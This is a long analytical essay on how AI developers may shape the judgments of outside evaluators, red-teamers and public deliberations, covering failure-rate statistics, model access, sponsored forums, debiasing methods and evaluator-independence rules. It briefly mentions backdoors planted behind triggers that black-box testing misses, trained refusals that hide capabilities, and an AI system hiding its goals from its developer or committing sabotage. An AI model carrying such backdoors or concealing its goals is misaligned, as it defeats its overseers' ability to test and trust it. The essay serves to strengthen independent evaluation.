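The main patterns held when the researchers used a leading commercial model as the attacker or the target. Nobody appears to have run the same experiment with human red-teamers, who can ask what an instruction means, ignore it, or lose interest. They might follow a brief less closely than an AI agent does, though a contractor who wants to be hired again might follow it very closely.

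### What it means to find nothing

Even a well-briefed red-teamer can miss a rare failure by chance. Suppose a system fails once in every 1,000 attempts on average. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* attempts is 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>. With 500 attempts this is about 61%, so the red-teamer has about a 39% chance of seeing at least one failure. With 5,000 attempts, the chance of seeing at least one rises to about 99%.

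A red-teamer who has found no failures can also calculate how high the failure rate could still be. The usual method is to find the rate *p* at which there would be only a 5% chance of finding nothing. For 500 attempts, (1 − *p*)<sup>500</sup> = 0.05, so the failure rate could be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. (Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer.) If the public made a million similar requests a day, a 0.6% failure rate would mean about 6,000 failures daily.

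| Attempts without a failure | Chance of having seen a 1-in-1,000 failure | Highest failure rate still compatible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 5.8% |
| 500 | 39% | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 0.06% |

These figures assume that every attempt is equally likely to succeed and that attempts are independent. Real red-teaming departs from these assumptions in both directions. If 500 attempts consist of 50 ideas, each tried in ten slightly different wordings that succeed or fail together, the red-teamer has effectively made 50 attempts, and the first row of the table applies.

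A skilled red-teamer, on the other hand, learns from each near miss and tries something more promising. If skill raises the chance of success on each attempt from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, 500 attempts will find the failure 99% of the time. A clean result from such a person is therefore much more reassuring than the formula implies. But the failure rate then depends on the red-teamer as well as the system, and a more skilled attacker may succeed more often. And if the brief rules out the area where the failure lies, even a skilled red-teamer has no chance of finding it, however many attempts they make.

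### Three kinds of access

The developer controls the rest of the search through access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) divides this into access to the model, information about the model, and time. It found that outsiders often had little of all three, though it predates METR's long projects inside Anthropic.

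Evaluators can have three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access also lets them see some internal signals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word, and train the model further. White-box access lets them inspect and alter all of the model's internal workings. With black-box access, evaluators are most often falsely reassured by refusals, because they may not be able to tell whether a model is unable to do something or has only been trained to refuse. If it has only been trained to refuse, anyone who later gets past the safeguards can still use the ability. Developers can largely solve this by supplying a version that hasn't been trained to refuse, which still counts as black-box access.

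If deeper access lets evaluators read a model's probabilities directly, they may also see that a harmful answer has a 1-in-1,000 chance without having to wait for it to appear. Some hidden behaviours are very hard to find from outside. Charnock and colleagues point out that black-box methods have proved unreliable for detecting backdoors, which are behaviours someone has planted to appear only in response to a particular trigger.

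Evaluators need information such as the training data, the setup of the finished product, the developer's own test results and the design of the safeguards. If they don't know that the training data covered a dangerous subject, they may never test the model on that subject. If they don't know which tools the product will include, they may test and approve a weaker system than the public gets. The developer's test results also help, provided the developer hasn't shared only the good ones.

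The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues write that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or rerun ones that failed. A model may then seem incapable of a dangerous task only because the evaluator's software broke. Time also limits the number of attempts. A team that makes 500 independent attempts a week has a 39% chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 failure after one week and an 86% chance after four. But during a longer evaluation, the developer may keep changing the model and release a version that the evaluators never saw.

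More of one kind of access only partly makes up for a lack of another. Internal signals can save evaluators time by letting them get precise results from fewer attempts. But even a complete description of the training data may not help them find a backdoor, and evaluators who have five days can make little use of a thousand pages of documents.

### The case for limits and the reply

Developers have serious reasons for restricting access. An evaluator who studies a safeguard closely learns how to defeat it, and a leak could help criminals. Detailed outputs can reveal trade secrets about how a company built its model, and evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how between them. Supervising outsiders takes staff time, and a long evaluation can delay a release. Ahmad and colleagues add that red-teamers with early access may gain an unfair advantage in their own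 research or business, and that findings about an unfinished model may be obsolete by its release.

The leading developers make a more positive case for narrow assignments in the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). Few outsiders have both skill in testing AI and deep knowledge of a field such as biological weapons, and their methods vary in quality. It therefore makes sense to direct them to the results that matter most, such as a score just below a danger threshold. A list of known weaknesses saves them from rediscovering what the developer has found, and a clear policy on forbidden content lets them recognise a failure.

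The Frontier Model Forum also accepts much of the case against relying on such assignments. It says assessors who choose their own methods can reveal risks "invisible to internal evaluation frameworks", and that adversarial testing can expose weaknesses that tests agreed in advance might miss.

Evaluators and their allies reply that developers could reduce most of the dangers without restricting access so much. Charnock and colleagues suggest letting evaluators work through an interface that keeps the model on the developer's servers, or in a secure room on its premises, with accounts that expire and a record of everything they do, measures that other industries already use. Charnock and colleagues consider grey-box access with substantial information "clearly within reach" for leading developers, though they think full white-box access may have to wait for better security tools. Brundage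 and colleagues likewise argue that high-stakes questions may require access to a model's internals. They found that outsiders rarely got a model more than a few weeks before launch.

The security proposals seem convincing for most grey-box work, since companies have already let some outsiders train their models further or see word probabilities. But the proposals don't address the release schedule. A developer that wants to give evaluators 20 business days with the final model has to finish it a month before launch, and a competitor may use that month to release first.

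## How sponsors and briefing materials affect public deliberators

Public deliberators depend mostly on the organiser's briefing and on each other, whereas red-teamers can at least try an AI system themselves. An AI developer that sponsors a deliberation may have a say in the topic, the briefing and how the results are used. Most developer-sponsored exercises have been about how AI products should behave, so they are only indirect evidence about judgments of risk.

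### The steps of a deliberative poll

The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in 1988. Organisers have since held more than 150, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*. They first survey a random sample of the population, then send participants briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal. Participants meet for a weekend, in person or online, and talk in small groups with trained moderators. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of competing experts and politicians, who answer them in front of everyone. Participants then take the survey again. The organisers take the change in answers to show what the public would think if it knew more.

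*The Academic debate*, by Fishkin and Luskin, describes an additional questionnaire for a Europe-wide poll, given to participants when they arrive at the event. If it repeats some questions from the first survey, researchers can tell how much people changed their minds before arriving and how much during the event.

The changes in opinion can be large. In a South Korean poll in 2011, support for humanitarian aid to the North regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43% to 78%. In a London poll in 2010, support for making politicians and officials disclose their contacts with lobbyists fell from 89% to 59%. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab lists both polls under "Selected Results", so typical changes are probably smaller.

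A sponsor can influence most steps of a public deliberation. It can choose the topic and country, decide which proposals to include, comment on the briefing materials and suggest experts. It has a smaller role during the event, but afterwards it decides how to use the answers. The usual safeguards are balanced, published materials and experts who disagree with each other. But these safeguards work only within the chosen topic. For example, a brief can include excellent arguments for and against letting a chatbot use a person's past conversations while leaving out the question of whether the company should store them at all.

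### Briefings, discussion and moderators

If the briefing is the main reason people change their minds, a sponsor who can shape it has a lot of influence over the result. In *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003), Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer followed a small citizens' jury in Queensland, Australia, on the future of a controversial track through rainforest. The jurors changed their minds more while they were gathering information and thinking about it than during the formal discussion. The information phase came first, though, so some of those changes might otherwise have happened during the discussion.

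Cynthia Farrar and colleagues (2010) used a better design in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*. People from New Haven, Connecticut, and nearby towns discussed an airport expansion and the sharing of tax revenue between towns. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to start with each topic. Halfway through, they could compare people who had discussed a topic with people who had been invited and briefed in the same way but had not discussed it yet. Discussion had a large effect on opinions about revenue sharing, which few had thought about before, and only a slight effect on opinions about the airport, already a well-known local dispute. Most people have also thought little about the risks of an unreleased AI model, so discussion would probably affect their opinions about those risks more than it affected opinions about the airport.

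*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind experiment, also found large changes of opinion during discussion. In the experiment, 1,173 Americans read a neutral brief on a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, and gave their opinion. They then spent seven minutes reflecting with a chatbot that asked them questions, writing down their thoughts alone, or watching an unrelated video, before discussing the policy in groups of three. On a seven-point scale, people who watched the video moved by an average of 0.24 points during the video and 0.70 during the discussion. People who used the chatbot moved by 0.42 points while using it and 0.55 during the discussion. Over the whole session, opinions moved by nearly the same amount in all three conditions, 0.73 to 0.79 points.

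Reflection with the chatbot therefore affected the timing of people's opinion changes more than their size. But everyone had read the brief before giving a first opinion, so the experiment could not measure the brief's effect. Its results do not contradict Goodin and Niemeyer, whose jurors changed their minds partly because of what they were learning.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) found that opinions can shift in much the same way without group discussion. The study assigned 4,088 Americans to talk to one of six AI models, and most of these participants discussed proposals from four earlier deliberative polls. After about ten minutes of conversation, average opinions on the 65 proposals tended to move in the same direction as in the polls. The polls had also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, but the chatbots did not. Talking to other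 people may therefore do more to bring opinions together than to affect which way the average moves. If so, a slanted brief could shift the average, and the discussion could then make the result look like a consensus.

Researchers know less about the influence of individual expert witnesses. Everyone at a deliberative poll usually hears the same panel, so researchers can't compare participants with people who heard a different one. Moderators are easier to study because each small group can have its own. In *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (2013), Paolo Spada and James Vreeland found experimentally that moderators who weren't neutral could influence participants.

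A well-meaning moderator can also suggest a concern that participants didn't have. *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?* describes a small focus group that Moats and Ganguly held with teachers in Kolkata. The researchers suspected that ChatGPT's quiz questions would be too Western, and asked whether a sentence about a fox would be a problem for the students. A teacher said no, but the moderator still offered to make the question more local. When the researchers later asked what problems ChatGPT might cause, one teacher worried that it would produce such similar questions across the country that students could predict them. Teachers know their classrooms well enough to reject a moderator's suggestion, but few members of the public could reject the suggestion that an AI system was unlikely to hide its goals from its developer.

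### Frames that survive discussion

Discussion can weaken the effect of framing if participants have met different frames. In *Framing and Deliberation* (2003), James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson gave people articles that presented campaign finance reform as a matter of either free speech or special interests. The articles influenced people who did not discuss them and people who talked only with others who had read the same version. The effect disappeared in groups that included readers of both versions.

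Random sampling gives a deliberative poll a mixture of prior opinions, but all the participants read the same brief. Mauro Barisione, in *Framing a Deliberation* (2012), and Aubin Calvert and Mark Warren, in *Deliberative Democracy and Framing Effects* (2014), worry about frames that shape the whole exercise, because people can discuss an issue thoroughly without noticing what the shared frame leaves out. Calvert and Warren still think a well-designed forum could overcome this problem. Druckman and Nelson's result suggests how, because it shows that people can correct for a frame when someone in the group has seen another.

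Companies have asked the public questions about AI that contain frames of this kind. In October 2024, Meta asked participants "how should AI agents provide proactive, personalized experiences for users?", according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. People with very different opinions could discuss that question for a weekend without considering whether AI agents should be proactive at all. A guiding question in Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) was where users see the most value in agents, which assumes they see some value.

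Meta and Stanford tested one such assumption in a November 2025 forum on AI glasses (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). The 319 American participants rated three proposals about who should control what the glasses record, then rated them again for a future ten years away in which many people wear such glasses. Support did not change significantly. This is mildly reassuring, but the same people answered both versions and may have wanted to be consistent. Giving the two versions to different people would have been a stronger test.

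People can also draw on their own experience when they discuss glasses that record strangers, since they have all been near someone with a phone camera. They have no similar experience with AI sabotage, so they would be less likely to notice what a briefing had left out.

### Meta's Community Forums

Meta held a forum on AI chatbots in October 2023 with Stanford's lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta chose the four countries: Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. An advisory committee vetted the briefing materials and provided many of the experts. The 1,545 participants discussed 38 proposals about how chatbots should behave, while a control group of 1,108 people only answered the surveys.

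In every country, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact was higher after the weekend than before it, by 4.1 to 8.8 percentage points. The pattern has continued. All ten national results that the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab lists from Meta's forums between 2023 and 2025 are increases, from 1.1 points in South Africa to 11.8 in Turkey.

A company that sells AI products would welcome these results, but they do not show that the materials were slanted. In Spain and the United States, agreement that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points during the 2023 forum, so participants evidently learned about chatbots' flaws too. Some may also have become more positive because they had tried a chatbot, as the share who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose by 7 to 12 points between the surveys.

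The forum on glasses gives better evidence against simple steering by the sponsor, because Meta sells AI glasses. Opposition to glasses that constantly process their surroundings and automatically choose what to capture rose from 55% to 73%. Support for no rules on their use in public fell from 36% to 24%. These shifts are the opposite of what Meta would have wanted if it was seeking public support for designing the glasses as it liked.

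Support for letting governments decide how people use the glasses in public rose from 32% to 39%. Much of this increase probably came from people forming an opinion rather than changing one, since the share who gave no opinion fell from 11% to 3%. The average answer on the 0-to-10 scale rose only from 4.05 to 4.25, a change that was not statistically significant.

Participants in the glasses forum could also ask a chatbot questions beforehand, and 57% did. The organisers had given it only the briefing materials, and it would not answer questions unrelated to those materials. This stopped it from introducing false or promotional claims from elsewhere, but also meant that participants could not use it to fill gaps they noticed in the brief.

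Software moderated the small groups in both forums. It managed the queue of speakers, prompted quiet people to talk and moved each group through the list of proposals. A flaw in the software could affect every group, whereas a biased human moderator would affect only a few. Keeping to the list also leaves less time for concerns that aren't on it.

Meta's community forums are easiest to criticize for what happens after the deliberation. Meta says that Stanford publishes the final report and that Meta's teams use the findings to "inform product and policy decisions". *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024), written by Meta's governance director, adds that publishing the results lets other companies, researchers and governments benefit. Publication makes it harder for Meta to hide an unwelcome result. But a company can be "informed" by a finding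 and still do the opposite, and Meta doesn't commit in either statement to explaining such a decision.

Meta has since shared control with others. Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash sponsored the Industry-Wide Forum of November 2025, in which 503 people in India and the United States discussed AI agents. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* says that the lab convened the companies and that the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, advised them. Having six sponsors makes it harder for one company to favour its own product. But all six have an interest in the public accepting AI agents, so they would be less likely to check each other on that.

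### OpenAI's grants and Anthropic's experiment

In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to design ways for the public to contribute to rules for AI. Moats and Ganguly analysed the call for proposals and the teams' reports, and heard from members of about half the teams. They found that OpenAI influenced the projects through the call and did not try to steer them after funding them. The call asked for methods that could work at large scale, required at least 500 participants, and sketched an example in which people voted on statements while a chatbot helped them clarify their views. Most of the teams proposed something similar.

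One team told Moats and Ganguly that OpenAI preferred principles, meaning statements about what an AI system should or should not do. Someone asked for a principle has to accept that the system will exist and suggest how it should behave. If the organiser instead asks what worries them, they can say they don't want it in their school or hospital. Moats and Ganguly think a good exercise should let participants conclude that they do not need the technology at all.

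OpenAI also said the results would not be binding, at least during the pilot. Marci Harris of the civic technology organisation POPVOX called exercises with nothing at stake "market research". That seems too harsh for a pilot, since binding a company to the output of an untested method would be odd. But some of the teams suspected that OpenAI already had a plan and was not very interested in the results. Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues (2024) say in *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* that large online dialogues are too often one-off experiments, partly because they require so much staff time and political will from institutions.

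For Collective Constitutional AI, published in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants voted on statements and could add their own. The organisers wrote the first statements, removed unsuitable or duplicate ones, and turned those with broad support into a set of principles. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the public's principles and compared it with a model trained on Anthropic's own principles.

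The participants received little briefing material and could raise subjects the organisers had not thought of, so they were less likely to adopt a shared frame. The disadvantage is that they had little help with technical questions when they voted. Anthropic also decided which of the public's principles to use. In 2024 it added a principle on disability rights from this project to the rules for its Claude 3 models, but it did not adopt the full set.

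| Exercise | Who set the topic | Who informed participants | What the sponsor did with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's chatbot forum, 2023 | Meta, working with Stanford | Briefing materials vetted by an advisory committee, which also supplied many experts | Stanford published it; Meta says such findings inform its decisions |
| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | Each team, within OpenAI's call | Each team | Not binding; OpenAI later worked with some of the teams |
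| Anthropic's experiment, 2023 | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | Mostly other participants, through their statements | Trained an experimental model; later adopted one principle |

A Google DeepMind study comes closer to the subject of AI risk. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had 746 Americans help divide budgets for AI safety. In one version they joined a discussion with four AI agents, and in another an AI agent interviewed them and then argued on their behalf. The researchers fixed the options in advance. On privacy, for example, participants divided the money among consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data. Someone who wanted the money to go to slowing AI development could not choose that in the budget.

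Anthis and colleagues also found that people who care more about making a good impression gave higher satisfaction ratings to every version. Organisers often cite such ratings as a sign of quality, such as the scores of at least 8 out of 10 that participants in every country gave Meta's 2023 forum. Participants may give these high ratings partly out of politeness.

The researchers suggest that AI agents representing members of the public could one day discuss confidential company information. That would give public deliberators a say on questions now reserved for a few evaluators. But the people represented could not read or check what the company had told their agents, and would have to trust it.

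### The collective dialogues of 2023

One of the ten OpenAI-funded projects shows how hard it can be to interpret a change of opinion. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes how the project used Remesh, an online platform, to write guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccines, and wars and conflicts. Konya works for the company that runs Remesh. Each set took about two weeks, cost roughly $10,000, and involved at least 1,500 Americans.

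The team held three dialogues on each subject. In the first, 250 to 300 people read background material, wrote answers to open questions and voted on each other's answers. GPT-4 turned the answers with the broadest support into 30 to 40 draft rules, and the team chose 7 to 15 of them. Experts from the team's personal networks suggested changes, and another 250 to 300 people commented on the result. About 1,000 people then voted on the final version, and 75 to 81% supported it.

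The figure for medical advice was 75%, but the sample was unusually keen on AI. In the final dialogue on that subject, 31% of participants were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 10% in a national survey by the Pew Research Center. Only 26% were more concerned than excited, compared with 52% nationally. Support for the guidelines was 87% among the excited, 78% among those who felt both equally, and 54% among the concerned. With the national shares as weights, overall support would be

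(0.10 × 87 + 0.36 × 78 + 0.52 × 54) ÷ 0.98,

or about 66%. (The three national shares add up to 98%.) That is still a clear majority, and Konya and colleagues acknowledge that true support could be up to ten points lower than they measured.

Before and after the first two kinds of dialogue, the team also asked people whether the public has insights that could help guide how AI assistants answer difficult questions. The share who said yes rose every time. The researchers call this basic evidence that deliberation had changed people's views.

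The session may well have improved participants' opinion of the public. Someone who expected nonsense from strangers and then read dozens of thoughtful answers would have good reason to think better of the public. But participants had also just spent their time supplying the public's insights to organisers who plainly hoped to find them useful. Answering "no" at the end would have meant telling the organisers that the session was a waste of time. That pressure could produce the same rise through a demand effect.

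A second before-and-after question has a similar problem. In the final dialogue, people said whether they supported the guidelines, rated each rule separately, and then gave their overall view again. Support rose every time. Reading the rules closely may have convinced them, but a person who has just approved of ten separate rules may also feel inconsistent rejecting the guidelines as a whole.

This project's safeguards were better than its before-and-after evidence. Konya and colleagues published their code and data, reported how their sample differed from the public, and warned that biased or ignorant facilitators could damage the process. They suggested giving facilitators detailed instructions that leave them fewer choices. This would help make sessions more consistent, but it would not remove any bias in the instructions themselves.

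### What a control group would add

A control group shows how much people's answers change for reasons unrelated to the exercise. In the DeepMind experiment by Li and colleagues, 17% of the people who watched an unrelated video changed their answer about the policy within minutes, compared with 30% of those who talked to the chatbot. Without the control group, a reader might have attributed all the changes in the chatbot group to reflection.

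Different control groups rule out different explanations. In this invented example, researchers ask whether the public has useful insights about AI and randomly assign people to four groups.

| Group | Rise in "yes" answers |
|---|---|
| Answers the survey twice and does nothing else | 2 points |
| Takes part in a similar session about city parks | 6 points |
| Takes part in the AI session without learning who sponsored it | 10 points |
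| Takes part in the AI session and knows a developer sponsored it | 13 points |

Of the 13 points, 2 come from things such as news reports and answering the same question twice, 4 from taking part in any session of this kind, 4 from discussing AI in particular, and 3 from knowing the sponsor. A researcher who studied only the fourth group would have attributed all 13 points, rather than 4, to discussing AI.

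Even this design would not fully separate learning from the demand effect. People who discussed parks may have learned that strangers can be sensible, or may have wanted to please the organisers, and either could explain their extra 4 points. To separate the two, researchers could hint to some participants that they expected higher answers and to others that they expected lower ones, as de Quidt and colleagues did.

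Meta's forums have control groups whose members only answer the surveys. Chang and colleagues compare the changes in both groups, which is an advantage over the OpenAI-funded dialogues. But the published table of positive views about AI gives only the participants' figures. The two groups may also have differed in who stayed to the end. Of the people invited to the 2023 weekend, 39% took part, while 74% of the control group completed the second survey. People who spend a weekend discussing chatbots may be more open to changing their minds about them than people who only fill in a form.

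Hewitt and colleagues used a control group more like the one that discussed parks. A quarter of their participants talked to an AI model about travel, and changes in this group's opinions were not significantly related to the results of the earlier polls. This suggests that simply using a chatbot did not cause the pattern in the main group. But the researchers used Meta's 2023 forum as one of their standards for healthy influence, and they also tested one of Meta's models. If the forum's materials had tilted people towards the company's view of chatbots, a model with the same tilt would have scored well. Hewitt and colleagues accept that experts who prepare briefing materials cannot be completely neutral.

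The four-group experiment would not be very expensive to run. Researchers who compared only final answers would need about 3,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 3-point effect of the sponsor's name, assuming about 70% say yes. At the $6 to $8 per participant that Konya and colleagues spent, the whole experiment would cost roughly $90,000 to $120,000, about the size of one of OpenAI's grants.

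## Which safeguards work and how the bias could be measured directly

An evaluator can resist a developer's influence by thinking differently, by hearing the developer's view later, or by working under rules that limit the developer's power over them. Psychologists have tested mental techniques in many experiments, and forensic scientists have developed procedures to control the order in which examiners see information. People who write about AI evaluation have focused almost entirely on rules.

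### Considering the opposite

Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer tested the best-known mental technique, arguing against the anchor, in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000). They showed 60 German mechanics and dealers a ten-year-old car, mentioned a price of either 2,800 or 5,000 marks, and asked what the car was worth. Half of the experts were first asked to say what argued against the price they had heard. Among the other half, those who heard the higher price valued the car at roughly 1,000 marks more, an anchoring index of just under 0.5. Among the experts who gave counterarguments, the gap was only about 350 marks, an index of about 0.16.

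This result fits the selective recall explanation of anchoring. A reviewer who reads that the risk is 0.1% could therefore list reasons 0.1% might be too low before giving an estimate. The experts in the experiment relied less on the suggested price, but the experiment doesn't show that they became more accurate. Relying less on the price is an improvement only if they had been giving it too much weight.

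A general instruction to be fair seems to reduce bias much less than a specific instruction to imagine the opposite result. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one finding that executions deter murder and the other that they don't. People thought the study supporting their own side was better done, and asking them to be as objective as possible made no real difference. The bias largely disappeared when the researchers told people to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite. An AI reviewer can do this for every test in a risk report. For example, if a model passes a test in an unrealistic setting, the reviewer can ask, "Would I have dismissed this setting as unrealistic if the model had failed?"

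Warnings don't help much either. In *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (1996), Timothy Wilson and colleagues warned people that a number they had seen could influence their answers, and it still did. Neal and Grisso suggest a reason in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Bias in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (2014). They think deliberate slanting is a smaller problem for their profession than influences that evaluators don't notice, and people can't correct for an influence if they don't know how large it is. Yet when Patricia Zapf and colleagues surveyed more than 1,000 forensic mental health evaluators in 2018, most believed they could reduce bias by willpower, a belief that leaves them little reason to accept an inconvenient procedure.

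Asking for the number that an interested party has left out is a useful habit. Neal and Grisso describe the trial of John Hinckley, who shot President Reagan in 1981. A psychiatrist for the defence testified that a third of people with schizophrenia have unusually wide grooves in the brain, compared with under 2% of other people. If only 0.5% of people have schizophrenia, then out of 10,000 people about 17 have both the illness and the wide grooves, while 199 have only the grooves. The grooves alone would therefore imply about an 8% probability of schizophrenia. Hinckley was not a random member of the public, so 8% is too low for him, but the jury needed the missing figure to judge the testimony. A reviewer who reads that a safe model would nearly always pass a test should likewise ask how often a dangerous model would pass.

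These techniques have limits. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker found in *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002) that people who had to list ten ways an event could have turned out differently became more convinced that the actual outcome had been inevitable, apparently because they struggled to think of ten. So a reviewer should probably look for only two or three serious objections. More elaborate methods don't necessarily work better, since the evidence table that Otzipka and Volbert tested had no significant effect. A reviewer also can't think of an objection that depends on a test result the developer never mentioned.

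### When disclosing a conflict makes advice worse

Evaluators who can't avoid a conflict of interest usually declare it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed how this can go wrong. Participants earned more for accurate guesses of the value of jars of coins, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jars closely sent them suggestions. The researchers paid some advisers more when the participants' guesses were accurate, and others more when the guesses were high.

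Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average, while advisers paid for high guesses suggested about $20. When participants learned how the advisers paid for high guesses earned their money, those advisers' suggestions rose to about $24. Participants discounted the advice more, but not enough, and their average guess rose from about $17 to $18. The advisers may have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, and they may also have felt freer to mislead people who had been warned.

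Later experiments found conditions in which disclosure helps. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang (2009) found that it reduced bias when the people receiving advice could punish the adviser. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict, and many avoided one when they knew they would have to disclose it. Sah later found that disclosure can make advice less biased when it reminds professionals of their duty to put clients first. The damage in the original experiment therefore depended partly on advisers being unable to avoid their conflict, facing no penalty, and having no professional standards to meet.

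Disclosing a conflict of interest can also make advice harder to reject. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that people trusted an adviser less after learning of a conflict but felt more pressure to comply, because refusing would imply that they thought the adviser was corrupt. The pressure fell when someone else disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private.

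It is best for AI evaluators to disclose ties before the work starts, to someone who can change the team. METR's published statement that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies comes after the judgment, when readers can do little except trust the judgment less. But METR has professional standards and a reputation to lose, so the coin experiment doesn't give us reason to think that its openness made its reviews worse.

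### Recording a judgment before hearing the developer's

Forensic scientists have a more practical answer: keep the interested party's view from the examiner until the examiner has written down a judgment. In one case, two analysts in the US state of Georgia, who knew about the other evidence, concluded that a suspect could have contributed to a mixture of DNA from a gang rape. Itiel Dror and Greg Hampikian (2011) gave the same DNA data to 17 analysts who knew nothing about the case. Only one agreed, while 12 excluded the suspect and four found the data inconclusive. The 17 worked in a different laboratory and may have applied different rules, so knowing about the case might not explain all of the disagreement.

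In 2008, Dan Krane and colleagues proposed sequential unmasking, a procedure for forensic DNA analysis. The analyst first studies the crime scene sample and records which genetic markers are present, which are doubtful, and how many people probably contributed. The analyst sees the suspect's profile only after recording this. An analyst who has the profile from the start may accept a faint signal as real because it matches, or dismiss one as noise because it doesn't. In a later version by Dror and colleagues (2015), analysts can revise their first reading within limits, but they must record each change.

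A panel reviewing a risk report could work in the same way:

1. Before the developer sends anything, each reviewer lists the ways the system could cause serious harm and the evidence that would change their mind.
2. A coordinator, who is neither on the panel nor employed by the developer, removes the risk ratings and arguments from the developer's report. Reviewers get the test results, the methods and the facts about the system.
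3. Each reviewer privately records a risk estimate, a range around it, and the evidence that mattered most.
4. The coordinator releases the developer's argument and then its rating. Reviewers record a new estimate after each.
5. Reviewers put questions to the developer in writing. Any calls come last.
6. For each change, the reviewer notes what prompted it. The published review gives the first and last estimates.

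The log helps separate learning from bias. If a reviewer's estimate falls after a friendly call that added no facts, the call may have biased the reviewer or helped them understand something. The log shows the reviewer's colleagues which part of the change to question.

Step 3 fails when only the developer can explain the evidence. A reviewer who doesn't know that a certain error code means the network went down may be unable to make sense of a file of test results, and any risk estimate they give is mostly a guess. This guess can also do harm, because people who have committed themselves in writing may defend their first answer against good reasons to change it. The coordinator can reduce the problem by first collecting factual questions and asking an engineer to answer them without discussing the overall risk, though the answers may still include interpretation, such as saying that a test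 "didn't really work". Asking reviewers for a wide range rather than a single number would make it easier for them to revise their estimates.

Hiding a developer's rating is also hard when its view is well known. Anthropic has repeatedly and publicly called the risk from its models low or very low, so an experienced reviewer could guess the missing rating. This is even harder with embedded evaluators, who may hear the company's opinion in casual conversation, though they could still write down an estimate on their first morning. The procedure also doesn't address the developer's choice of tests, since a reviewer who has seen only three of five experiments can record an independent judgment that rests on the wrong evidence.

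Most of the support for sequential unmasking comes from experiments showing that context affects examiners, and much less comes from trials of the procedure itself. A review organisation could still reasonably try it, because a panel would need only a coordinator and perhaps an extra day, and its log would be useful even if the estimates did not change.

### What the proposed rules would change

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes AEF-1 as a standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. The open letter in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) recommends AEF-1 as an example and sets out conditions on the same subjects. Its more than 100 signatories include the well-known AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, along with many people who run or work for evaluation organisations and would benefit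 from the protections.

They want developers to use evaluators that the developers do not own or govern, that have no other significant business with the developers, and that take no payment dependent on the findings. They would still allow an ordinary fee, which leaves the same gap as California's law. The condition about other business is stricter, and a consulting firm that also earns money by helping clients adopt a developer's models might well fail it.

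The signatories also want protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report. These measures address evaluators' fear of being punished for such a report, which a ban on contingent payments doesn't. Another condition is that developers host several evaluation organisations and let them publish their disagreements. Anthropic is working with METR, Accenture and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. If each covers a different danger, readers won't have two assessments of the same question to compare.

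Some of the conditions could increase a developer's influence. The signatories ask for the same level of access as a highly privileged employee and for "candid and direct one-on-one communication with relevant staff". This makes it much harder to hide evidence, but also gives staff more opportunities to explain what the evidence means. The letter has no condition on when evaluators should form their own view.

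Adopting a standard doesn't settle every term, either. The AI Evaluator Forum lists METR's Frontier Risk Report among the early uses of AEF-1, but METR still let companies leave that project without public notice. The letter would put a time limit on the redaction process and allow redactions only for "critical interests" such as intellectual property and security. Anthropic could probably have defended many of its November redactions on those grounds.

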